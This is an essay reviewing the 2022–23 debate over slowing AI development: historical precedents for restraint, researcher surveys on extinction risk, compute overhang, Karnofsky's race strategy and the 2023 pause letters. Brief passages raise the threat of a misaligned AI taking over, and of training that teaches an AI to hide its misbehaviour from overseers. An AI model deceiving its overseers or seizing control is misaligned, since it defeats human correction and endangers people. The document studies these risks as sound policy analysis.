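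Human cloning and genetic engineering are the examples most relevant to the race objection. Grace thought they would make a country more competitive, yet as far as she knew, countries barely pursued them, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. Someone in China went to prison for editing babies' genes. But a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for the clones to grow up, so the temptation to move first is much weaker than with a technology that brings benefits within a year.

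Valuable inventions can also develop slowly even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans. Grace guessed from such cases that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance and law, had made a similar argument that August in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States had started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, he wrote, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. These cases suggest that states can forgo a technology even when it has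 military value. Technologies have also been delayed by mistake, as in England, where people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas thought such cases were easy to miss because unbuilt weapons get little mention, while the failures of arms control are well remembered. People who do hear of one may assume that the technology could never have worked. His longer list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed much more analysis. He attributed the decline of electric cars in early twentieth-century America to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but one reader suspected that the batteries were not good enough.

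Even a long list of technologies that people held back can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the tempting ones that people built. It does refute the idea that restraint is unheard of, which was most of what Grace needed. Maas was more cautious about applying the lesson to AI. He thought states had found it easier to hold back unilaterally when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public was averse to it. He thought these features were absent or weaker for AI.

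### Asilomar and nuclear power

The moratorium on recombinant DNA is Grace's strongest example. She described it in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. In the 1970s some biologists were putting genes that cause cancer into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium used in many kinds of experiment. Somebody realised that a cancer-causing strain might spread between people and become a global disaster. A group of scientists called for a moratorium on this research and got one, although many of their colleagues objected. One objector compared science to going into a jungle where a tiger might eat you, and thought scientists had to go anyway.

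At the Asilomar conference, scientists sorted experiments into classes and wrote rules for each. In the milder classes, researchers could go ahead but had to give up habits such as pipetting by mouth. As Grace remembered it, the rules prohibited the most dangerous class altogether. This halted a category of work until people could show that it was safe, which is one of the things she meant by slowing AI. The scientists stopped without a treaty, before the experiments had hurt anyone.

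The interviewers had asked whether people ever slowed a technology that was actually dangerous, rather than one that merely worried them. Grace wasn't sure how dangerous the *E. coli* experiments were. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop themselves, but it may not have averted a disaster.

Nuclear power involves far more money but is a weaker analogy for AI. AI Impacts later studied it in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology because of harms that would not directly affect them. A lethal AI would also kill its developer, so a developer who believes in the danger should find it easier to resist than these technologies.

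Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths in a year. Italy banned nuclear power, and in the United States safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity reduced the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. After that, costs rose, steeply in the United States and more gradually in France. With fewer plants and fewer small experiments, engineers also learned more slowly how to build reactors cheaply and safely.

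A regulator can do this to reactors because they are expensive, take years to build and are hard to hide. Korzekwa pointed out that a data centre training an AI system may look just like one updating a search engine. The Asilomar biologists worked at ordinary laboratory benches, so their restraint depended on what other biologists would tolerate. AI research in 2022 had some features of both fields, because the largest models needed enormous numbers of chips but a small team could still find a better algorithm.

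The two cases also differ in military value. A gut bacterium that causes cancer would make a poor weapon, since it would spread to the attacker's own population. One of Grace's readers complained that society obstructed nuclear power stations but did comparatively little to obstruct nuclear bombs. If AI followed that pattern, regulation might hold back medical software while armies continued work on the systems that safety researchers fear most.

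Opponents of nuclear power had accidents to point to as well. Korzekwa noted that people still cite disasters such as Fukushima many years later, and that much of the public took Chernobyl as proof that nuclear power should be abolished, though it could equally have been an argument for better reactors. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so campaigners against AI would have to rely on smaller accidents or on argument. The Asilomar scientists are the closer precedent because they acted on a danger they could only imagine.

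Korzekwa's biggest doubt was whether companies had as much to gain from nuclear power as they do from AI. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is better public health, and no company gets paid for that. He expected the value of AI to be easier to capture, and noted that Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The same problem weakens the Asilomar comparison. Grace said in her interview that it is probably easiest to slow a technology before particular people stand to make piles of money from it next year, and by then some people already stood to make that kind of money from AI.

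### Who could slow AI

Grace thought the phrase "slowing down AI" made people imagine terrorism or an implausibly utopian global agreement. She offered eleven more ordinary routes.

Researchers can decline to advance AI and try to persuade others to do the same. Those who think their own work might kill everyone could organise and refuse together to do it. They could also write Asilomar-style precautions, deciding in advance that a lab should, for example, bring in outside reviewers or pause a line of research if some well-defined situation arises. Such a plan places little burden on a lab until then.

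Labs can publish less, and journals can help them. Grace's precedent was Szilárd's attempt to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. By her account, some physicists sent papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, and asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Szilárd also suggested funding scientists who went without credit, and circulating important papers among a limited group. The scheme let scientists keep secrets without sacrificing their careers. But its purpose was to slow Germany, and the Allies went on to build the bomb, so it is a better precedent for slowing a rival than for slowing a technology.

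By 2023, Grace was less sure about secrecy. She told Hear This Idea that a lab that announces a result but hides the method still encourages its rivals, because it is easier to do something once you know it can be done. But everyone else also learns from the announcement how far AI has come and what they should worry about.

Funders can stop paying for projects that produce powerful but poorly understood systems, and pay for theory that would explain them. Governments can regulate the production and trade of chips, and chip companies can choose their customers. In the interview, Grace also suggested that America should slow down a lot on its own, which she called a wild proposal. She thought this might convince China that the Americans were really afraid, which a promise could not do. China might also see it as an opportunity, and she presented the idea only as something to explore.

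The public can condemn dangerous work, and Grace expected broad disapproval to affect job choices, lab policies and national laws. Campaigners could encourage this disapproval with demonstrations of the risk, opinion pieces, television appearances or science fiction. If developers remained unconvinced, people could still bargain with them, pay them to stop or criticise them publicly.

Brundage had objected to this variety. He thought many of Grace's arguments were really for AI policy in general. He also thought that safety was held back at the time mostly by a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out, and that labs could show a lot more restraint without giving up much speed.

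The same complaint applies to her historical examples. The strep A rule prevented trials, Asilomar paused experiments, regulation priced reactors out of the market, and Szilárd hid results. American success in restricting reactors is no evidence that AI journals would agree to withhold papers, so each route needs its own precedent. But the variety helps Grace's narrower purpose, which was to argue against people who dismissed the whole range at once. An objection to one route often doesn't apply to the others. For example, researchers at Chinese labs may listen to an argument even though their labs can ignore an American law.

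### Coordination without a treaty

Grace was more interested in coordination that happens without negotiation than in treaties. People who call coordination hopeless usually imagine a prisoner's dilemma that only a strong treaty could solve, but she thought nuclear non-proliferation showed that even treaties were not so hopeless.

Her simplest example was that hardly anyone eats sand. Each person can see that it is a bad idea, so accurate information is enough. People also avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them beautiful, because it would now look strange. Norms about acceptable speech can survive even if few people believe in them, because those who fail to defend the norm may be punished by those who do. Similarly, governments that share an interest in not losing power to machines may pass similar laws separately, with no central body to organise them. She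 noticed that countries with quite different cultures had adopted similar restrictions on several of the technologies in her list.

Grace argues that building AI is like eating sand if it is bad for whoever does it, whatever anyone else does. One commenter replied that eating sand has no benefits, while a slightly better AI usually has some, such as prettier pictures or more accurate protein predictions, and doesn't kill anyone. The commenter argued that at some point another small step would be lethal, but nobody knows where that point is, so if 99 labs decide to stop and one disagrees, that one can still take the next step.

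Geoengineering shows how strong a stigma can be and how suddenly it can weaken. Korzekwa estimated that cooling the planet artificially could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists still prevented most research on it. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and two years later researchers were publishing more than twenty times as many papers on the subject. Korzekwa doubted that a taboo would work as well on AI, where many people had already built their careers.

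A norm against dangerous AI may also have to be much stricter than other norms. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that stops most plants prevents most of the harm, but a single AI system might be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Suppose 20 labs could build such a system and each has a 95% chance of obeying the norm. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Grace's examples suggest that their decisions would not be independent, since stigma spreads from person to person. Even a norm that eventually fails can delay dangerous AI.

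### What AI researchers believed

Coordination through information requires people to accept the information, which Grace thought was easier to achieve than her colleagues supposed. She couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago excitedly agreed with her. She suspected that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community, where opinions about AI affected people's status. She guessed that most other people had never heard the arguments. One of her readers, however, reported that friends and family thought the idea was crazy.

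Her better evidence was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which she had run with Ben Weinstein-Raun. They contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

The survey asked people to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5%. Of those who answered, 48% gave that outcome at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

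Random subsets of respondents also received a more direct question. One version asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked about the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. Grace's "5–10%" comes from these two medians. The second question covers only one way AI could cause the outcome, so its answer should have been lower. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, or that the more specific story had seemed more believable. A reader counted only 149 answers to the first version and 162 to the second.

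AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, writing to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues.

| Round | Responses | Response rate | Median, "extremely bad" outcome | Median, extinction or disempowerment | Median, the same from failure to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a 2023 mean of 16.2% for the general question, based on 1,321 answers. The mean is well above the median because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates.

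A low response rate could distort these figures if worried researchers were more likely to answer. Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the invitation to the 2023 survey mentioned only the future of AI progress and that about 95% of people who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result is hard to attribute to committed activists. Grace still treated the numbers as rough estimates rather than reliable forecasts.

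A researcher can accept the risk and still not want to slow down. On average, respondents to the 2022 survey gave good outcomes a combined probability of about 50% and bad ones about 31%. The survey also described computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may do what it was told in ways nobody wanted. While 58% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, only 27% thought working on it at the time was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 40% thought it was less valuable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports disagreement over whether faster or slower progress in the next five years would be better for humanity.

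Grace said that many people were already convinced but had not acted on it, and that helping them organise wasn't hard. The surveys support the first claim for a large minority of researchers, but they give less support to the second, because many respondents had reasons for carrying on. There was probably still room for persuasion, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That finding doesn't show how many would change their minds after more exposure.

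### Ten lab leaders, clumsy rules and a short delay

Grace guessed that a decent slowdown would not require convincing the whole field. She thought it would happen if the ten most relevant lab leaders came to see AI risk as a massive problem worth prioritising, though she admitted that she had little evidence for this.

Another of Grace's arguments counts against her case that restraint is practicable. To show that people could be persuaded, she pointed out that many safety-minded people had gone into capabilities research, and that some were running capabilities organisations. Those leaders presumably already considered AI risky, yet they were building it. A leader who believes in the danger but thinks their own lab is the most careful has a reason to go faster. Convincing ten leaders together might work better than convincing them separately, because each would have less to fear from the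 other nine. Even then, they would have to believe that stopping would help, and their investors would have to let them stop.

Grace was more confident that regulation didn't need to be clever, since people can obstruct genetic engineering without understanding it, and there are many more ways to make something work badly than well. Korzekwa said regulators' incentives help explain this. They get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but they get little credit when it goes well and are rarely held to account for blocking something good.

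Grace said that obstruction could do without discernment. One reader found this hard to reconcile with her claim that opposing AGI is not Luddism, because she wanted people to choose good technologies over bad ones, and that takes discernment. Nuclear regulation shows how much discernment can matter, since it slowed reactors and also the discovery of safer ones. A clumsy rule might also fail to slow AGI. Another reader guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would put their effort into better algorithms. Grace's claim about obstruction is most convincing for burdens on the whole field, and weaker for a limit on one input, such as spending on training runs.

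Finally, Grace claimed that even a year or two of delay would be worthwhile, though it would have drawbacks. Some people hoped that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. Grace sympathised, but thought that applying existing methods to medicine might provide much of what they wanted. She also listed reasons why faster progress might be safer, but thought these considerations could favour either faster or slower progress.

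Beckstead's figures from 2015 allow a rough test of whether delay is worthwhile. He put all other extinction risks at about 0.16 percentage points a year, so delaying AI by a year has to reduce the risk from AI by at least that much. Grace estimated the risk from AI at about 7%. If twenty more years of safety research would halve it, as in Beckstead's illustration, each year would remove an average of 0.175 points, making the delay barely worthwhile. This calculation counts only the benefit of research, not the changes in politics and public opinion that Grace hoped for.

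## Winter 2022–23: the objection that delay makes later AI more dangerous

Beckstead's figures rest on the assumption that delay changes how dangerous AI is only through the progress safety researchers make in the meantime. Rohin Shah thought that delay could itself make AI more dangerous. He had read only the introduction to a draft of Grace's essay when he commented on it, and he posted a lightly edited version of those comments under the published essay. He asked whether slowing AI would help, setting aside whether it was feasible.

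Shah mainly worried about overhang, meaning computing power and methods that pile up unused during a delay and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. He thought a larger overhang would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. He compared this to a saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, because better chips and methods let less capable people build dangerous things.

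Shah also expected a slowdown to fall hardest on developers who cared about safety. For example, the public might demand limits on computing power for "AGI companies". The limits would bind companies with AGI safety teams, but a company that scoffed at the idea of AGI could say it was only building powerful tools. A limit on all large training runs, whatever the developer calls its product, would avoid this problem. Shah's third reason, which he said applied only to himself, was that he had limited resources and preferred to spend them on getting people to use good alignment techniques.

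Grace's essay includes similar reasons why speed might be safer. If developers build what they can as soon as they can, progress should be smoother. It would then be harder for one group to get far ahead and gain power, and people would be less likely to trust systems that turned out to be much more capable than they expected. Safety research might also be more effective with more advanced AI to work on, so it could be better to save any slowing for later. Pushing ahead now might also use up progress that would otherwise come later, so that AGI would arrive at the same time but people would have longer to learn from systems that are not yet catastrophic. Grace found all of these reasons plausible but knew of no decisive analysis of any.

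### How an overhang builds up

Suppose labs stop large training runs for d years while other people keep improving chips and algorithms. Effective computing power is the amount of computation a lab uses, adjusted for how efficient its algorithms are. If a dollar buys g times as much effective computing power each year as it did the year before, a lab that spends the same amount on the first run after the freeze as on the last run before it gets g^d times as much.

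Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a figure Carlsmith used in his 2026 essay. At that rate, better algorithms alone make a unit of computation 2.8 times as useful after a year. If we also assume that chips provide twice as much computation per dollar every two years, g is 4. After a two-year freeze, a lab could then get 16 times the effective computing power of its last run for the same money.

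This number is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a jump of about 7-fold to 56-fold after two years, under the same assumption about chips.

The jump matters most if it carries developers past a dangerous threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears at four times the effective computing power of the last training run before the freeze. Without a freeze, a lab with a constant budget would reach that level in a year and could study weaker systems on the way. After a two-year freeze, its first run could exceed that level fourfold.

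But chips and algorithms are no better at the end of the freeze than they would have been without it, so the most powerful AI of that year is no more powerful than it would otherwise have been. People do lose the experience of living with the systems that would have come in between. Carlsmith describes the danger this way, as harm to a civilisation that has not adapted to the progress that built up.

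Shah's worry about takeover applies even without a jump. If AGI arrives two years later, it will have more and better chips to use. If running a system becomes cheaper at the same rate as training one, a budget that would have run one copy could then run 16. Even a smooth slowdown carries this risk if it delays AGI without slowing the improvement of chips and algorithms. The benefit of two more years of safety research has to be weighed against that risk.

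### What would make the jump smaller

A freeze would probably slow the work that creates the overhang. Labs that can't train larger models have less reason to order chips, and investors have less reason to pay for them. Researchers also need computing power to find out which algorithms work. Carlsmith expected algorithmic progress to slow during a pause that greatly reduced capabilities research and the computing power available for experiments. He also noted that AI systems might automate some of this research and speed it up.

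| Length of freeze | Jump if progress continues at full speed (g = 4) | Jump if progress takes twice as long (g = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 years | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 5 years | 1,024-fold | 32-fold |

The table leaves out spending, which could make the jump bigger. Paul Christiano argued that if people succeed in slowing the growth of training runs, they should expect faster growth later from a lower starting point. He made a similar point about training language models on human feedback, which made them more useful. In his view, withholding this method would lead people to underestimate what AI could do for longer, then invest more abruptly when they realised their mistake. He thought these effects would cancel most of the delay gained by withholding it.

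Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked on AI Impacts' 2022 survey, gave an example in a 2023 analysis of ways to slow AI. Suppose a lab would normally increase its training computation tenfold a year, but a rule limits it to twofold. After two years, the lab's training computation has grown fourfold instead of a hundredfold, so it is 1/25 of what it would have been. If the rule ends, the lab will try to catch up by increasing computation much faster than tenfold a year. He didn't expect it to catch up completely, because some of the tenfold growth would have come from the success of earlier models.

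Stein-Perlman also noticed that there was already a large overhang of money without any freeze. In April 2023 the final training run for a large language model cost about $40 million, while the biggest technology companies were worth around $1 trillion. He expected labs to spend much more within a few years, but was puzzled that nobody had yet spent $1 billion on a run. If something other than willingness to pay was holding labs back, it might also limit how quickly they could scale up after a freeze.

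Governments could also lift a freeze gradually. If the backlog is 16-fold and g is 4, doubling the permitted effective computing power every six months would never clear it, because the potential computing power would grow just as fast. Doubling it every three months would clear the backlog in two years. Each system would then be at most one doubling ahead of the last, but with only three months per step, testing might be rushed. Any developer who ignored the limit could also still use the backlog.

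As a related precaution, Carlsmith suggested tightening limits on computing power as algorithms improve. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, regulators would have to cut permitted computation eightfold over two years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. He calculated that a rogue developer with 10% of a pausing leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Algorithmic research is also much harder to detect than a large data centre, and he found the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects extremely scary. He still thought a large coalition could probably restrain dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but doubted it could do so for decades.

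### Whether to save the delay for later

If a lab is two years ahead of its rivals and can give up that lead only once, it has to choose when to slow down. Mauricio, a reader of Grace's essay, wanted people to prepare for a slowdown later, when he thought extra time would be worth more. He guessed that a year with quite advanced AI might be worth ten times as much to safety researchers as a year with the AI of 2022, which was the top of the range Larsen and colleagues had suggested, because researchers could test more of their ideas and would know better which kinds of system mattered. He also expected more people to support slowing down after they had seen clear demonstrations of the danger.

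Mauricio acknowledged that research takes time that money and better tools can't replace, since people have to discard bad theories before they find good ones. That could make early years valuable. But from what he knew of the history of science, discarding a bad theory also takes a lot of evidence, and he expected most of the evidence to come late.

One opponent of a pause later argued that alignment researchers had already had something like one before OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, when they had no system that remotely resembled a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and MIRI has since admitted that its efforts failed. On the other side, Matuschak observes in *Slow down AI*, a short note from July 2023, that much of the progress in understanding how neural networks work internally came from very small systems. For training on human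 feedback, he thought later research was probably better. The best time to slow down may therefore depend on which kind of safety research turns out to matter.

Having a dangerous system to study also doesn't guarantee success. One of Grace's readers asked why anyone expected progress on alignment before there were potentially dangerous AGIs to experiment with. Another replied that someone could have code that reliably produced a deceptive, power-seeking AGI and still not know how to write code that produced a safe one. If researchers lack the necessary theory, working with more dangerous systems may not help much.

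### Karnofsky's race through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a strategy for the late stage on his blog Cold Takes on the same day as Grace's essay. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) imagined a company about to build extraordinarily powerful AI. If it moves too fast, it may cause a global catastrophe, but if it waits, someone less careful may cause one. He compared this to a race through a minefield, where each runner wants to be ahead and a single mine can endanger everyone.

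Karnofsky divided developers and governments into cautious and incautious ones. He hoped the cautious ones would always have enough power between them to stop the others from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop such AI from causing a catastrophe. They might need powerful AI of their own to do this. He therefore thought it would be bad for cautious developers to stop developing AI entirely, because the incautious ones would probably end up with the more powerful systems.

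He wanted the cautious developers to put much more work into alignment than a commercial product needed, and to measure and demonstrate the danger so that others would slow down too. Companies could avoid racing each other by sharing safety information or even merging, if competition law allowed it. They should publish safety methods widely but protect their most powerful models from theft, including by foreign governments. Once they were confident that a system was safe, they should deploy it quickly to help with safety research, computer security and the detection of dangerous projects.

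Monitoring would develop in stages. Researchers would first design tests for dangerous systems, and leading companies would promise not to build or deploy anything that failed them. Employees and investors would press new companies to make the same promise, and governments would eventually put the tests into regulations and treaties. If a disaster seemed imminent, governments might have to stop projects by force with limited information. Karnofsky thought this would be hard even if safety took only 10% more effort, because there might be many developers and some wouldn't make that effort.

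The strategy incorporates part of the race objection. Restraint by cautious developers is useful only while they can still contain everyone else, which limits how long they can wait. It also depends on them judging their own systems honestly. Karnofsky wrote that, in principle, a company should deploy a system if not deploying it would be riskier. But he warned that a company could easily convince itself that its own systems were safer than everyone else's.

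Part of the plan assumes that companies would like to move slowly if they could trust their rivals to do the same. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, strongly rejected the idea that everyone wished to slow down but felt forced to race. If he was right, a deal that removed the fear of competitors would not be enough to slow companies that wanted to go fast anyway.

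### Which measures add time near the end

Stein-Perlman agreed that time would be most valuable near the end, when powerful models existed and people understood the situation better. Labs could also use that time for the extra work of making a particular model safe, known as the "alignment tax". But he thought slowing AI now was separate from slowing it later, and that a measure could do the first without the second.

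Convincing labs to publish less was his clearest example of a measure that slows AI both now and later. Persuading them to spend less on computing power, however, might only make them increase spending faster afterwards. He speculated that slowing Western labs now could also backfire if it made Western governments more worried about China, since they might then refuse to slow down when it mattered most. He also warned against measures that held back the leading or most careful labs and left more competitors close to the frontier.

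He thought small cuts in spending would gain little time because effective computing power grew so quickly. If it quadruples each year, a lab that halves its budget for a training run can match the full-budget run six months later. Gaining more time would take a bigger change, such as a ban on certain kinds of training.

None of this made him want to speed up. He agreed that more time with more powerful models would be good if labs could increase capabilities today without bringing AGI closer. But he thought that more capabilities today usually did bring AGI closer, and so reduced the time available without adding any near the end. This directly answers the last of Grace's reasons for speed, although he cautioned that nobody had a great model of what drives AI progress in the long run.

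One commenter on Stein-Perlman's analysis added that slowing AI is useless if it slows alignment research by the same amount. Stein-Perlman mostly agreed, but noted that extra time could still help people understand the risks and improve governance. A broad ban on training large models could easily slow both equally, because safety researchers would lose access to new models along with everyone else.

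### Whether the right moment will come

The argument for waiting assumes that the total amount of delay available is fixed, so using a year now leaves one less for later. That may be true of a lab's lead over its rivals, but a law that slows everyone doesn't use up anyone's lead. Early delay might also lead to more delay, though neither Grace nor Stein-Perlman had measured this effect. Grace hoped that one year of delay might persuade people to grant more. Stein-Perlman agreed that slowing AI would leave more time for work on slowing it, but thought the effect was too small to matter much.

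Early restraint might also make later restraint more feasible. Karnofsky wanted labs to start practising immediately, for example by deciding case by case what to publish and by testing systems that were probably harmless. He expected their first attempts to be clumsy. He also wanted companies to have boards and executives who could give up profit for safety, since a standard corporation might be sued for withholding a product. These preparations need not slow AI much, but a government would probably struggle to stop a training run in an emergency if it had never inspected one.

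Waiting is also risky because people may not recognise the moment to stop. A reader asked Karnofsky whether labs would have tests for when to pause or would just know it when they saw it. He agreed that this was a concern. He said people who thought constantly about the risks should in theory be able to decide sensibly, but in practice there was a lot to do beforehand to make a pause more likely, including work on safety standards. In his essay, he explains that the signs might be ambiguous because developers who train a system not to misbehave may unintentionally teach it to hide its misbehaviour until nobody can stop it.

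Even a clear demonstration of danger may have little effect. Stein-Perlman mentioned a paper showing that AI designed for drug discovery could be misused. He would have expected it to alert people to the danger of misuse, but as far as he knew it had changed nothing. He thought slowing AI would allow time for more warning signs to appear. But some of them might convince people that AI was powerful and not that it was dangerous, which would make them keener to build it.

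Suppose a lab can slow down for only one year, and a late year is worth ten early ones, as Mauricio guesses. The lab should save the year if it has more than a 10% chance of recognising the right moment and actually stopping. If a late year is worth only twice as much as an early one, the chance has to be above 50%. So if people are unlikely to act in time, saving the year makes sense only when a late year is worth much more than an early one.

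Carlsmith wanted rules that applied at every stage of development, rather than a single pause on which everything depended. Developers would have to show that each step was safe before taking it, so the race would not simply resume when a pause ended. He also wanted governments to "build the brakes" before they knew whether they would need them. This approach reduces the danger of a sudden jump because it allows intermediate systems, and it avoids having to identify the best moment for delay. It still needs someone to judge each step, and he thought rival countries would find it hard to let a shared inspector see their most valuable secrets.

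Delay has other drawbacks besides overhang. Bostrom argued in 2026 that, if only the interests of people now alive count, the best delay is usually short and comes late. At most it might last a few years after developers have built the most advanced systems they can make safe. A safe superintelligence might have saved people who die in the meantime. Carlsmith put the background death rate at about 0.75% a year and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thought this would be quite easy for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

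An overhang raises that requirement. If a year of research lowers risk by one percentage point but the larger jump adds half a point, the delay lowers risk by only half a point. Carlsmith also gave a reason to stop earlier. AI may reduce the difficulty of developing biological weapons faster than defences improve. In that case, a late pause would hold the world at a more dangerous level of technology than an early one.

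## 2023: how the proposals relate to the public calls for a pause

Within ten days in March 2023, three texts brought the argument for slowing AI to a general audience. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March. On 20 March the news site Vox published *The case for slowing down AI* (2023) by its reporter Sigal Samuel. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause. On 29 March *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky demanding an indefinite worldwide halt.

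The three asked for very different things, and only Samuel's article clearly draws on the 2022 proposals.

### From Grace's essay to Vox

Grace had opened her essay with the heading "Averting doom by not building the doom machine". Samuel wrote that people could "just ... not build the doom machine", and called this idea practically taboo in the technology industry. Samuel interviewed Grace, quoted the essay several times, and used its examples of strep A vaccines, Asilomar, human cloning and Szilárd's secrecy. She also repeated Grace's argument that China could propose a mutual slowdown if fear of China was the only thing keeping America from slowing down.

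Samuel organised the article around three objections to slowing down that people had argued over in 2022: that technology is inevitable, that China would win the race, and that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. In February, a few days after Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, she had asked the company's executives about slowing down. They told her that America couldn't risk it because it was in a two-way race with China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at Georgetown, thought China might move more slowly than America, because its government wanted technology it could control and an unpredictable chatbot might talk about politics.

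Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Samuel that in her ideal world developers would stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years. Society would get used to the existing systems while researchers studied their safety until further study taught them little. Developers would then make slightly more powerful systems and wait another five to ten years. She didn't expect this to happen. She also feared the overhang from a long pause, and preferred twenty years of gradual progress to an 18-year halt followed by two years of very fast progress.

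Samuel gave more attention than Grace to harms that AI was already causing. An Amazon hiring system had learned to reject women because it looked for applicants like those the company had hired before, which Samuel saw as a small case of the alignment problem. Barnett had worried in December about alliances with people who opposed AI for other reasons, but on Samuel's account, concerns about bias and extinction have partly the same basis. People with these concerns may still want different rules. For example, a halt to training larger models would not fix a biased hiring system already in use.

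### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the developers could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

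The halts Grace had imagined would last until people were confident the work was safe. The letter includes a similar condition, that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Nobody had much reason to expect that confidence within six months. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance measures would undoubtedly take longer, and hoped the letter would help build the political will for them. The six months therefore look more like an opening demand than an estimate of how long it would take to make the work safe.

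The threshold was also imprecise. The institute suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4. A fixed limit on computation would also have become less restrictive during the pause. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues later estimated, a lab could have gotten about 1.7 times as much out of the same computation by the end of the pause.

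The institute responded to the concern that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system that might escape control. But Larsen and colleagues had guessed only that the careful labs were more than six months ahead, so a pause that nobody else observed might have used up much of their lead. The institute's answer is much stronger if every leading developer takes part.

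If the pause had delayed AGI by a full six months, a field of 300 alignment researchers would have gained 150 researcher-years. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because labs could have spent the six months on algorithms, smaller models and preparations for the next large run.

### How Yudkowsky came to demand a halt

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter calling for it. He did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take half as long, which is about sixty times the length of the proposed pause.

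He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and the large GPU clusters used for them, indefinitely and worldwide, with no exception for militaries. Governments would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

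A year earlier, Yudkowsky had doubted that restraint would gain more than a year or two, except through "complete severe halts across the whole Earth" in both hardware and software progress. The *Time* article describes what such a halt would require. He had expected any delay to be short because chips would spread and algorithms would improve, so he proposed tracking GPUs and lowering the ceiling on computing power for training. Because some developer would always refuse to hold back, he no longer relied on developers' consent.

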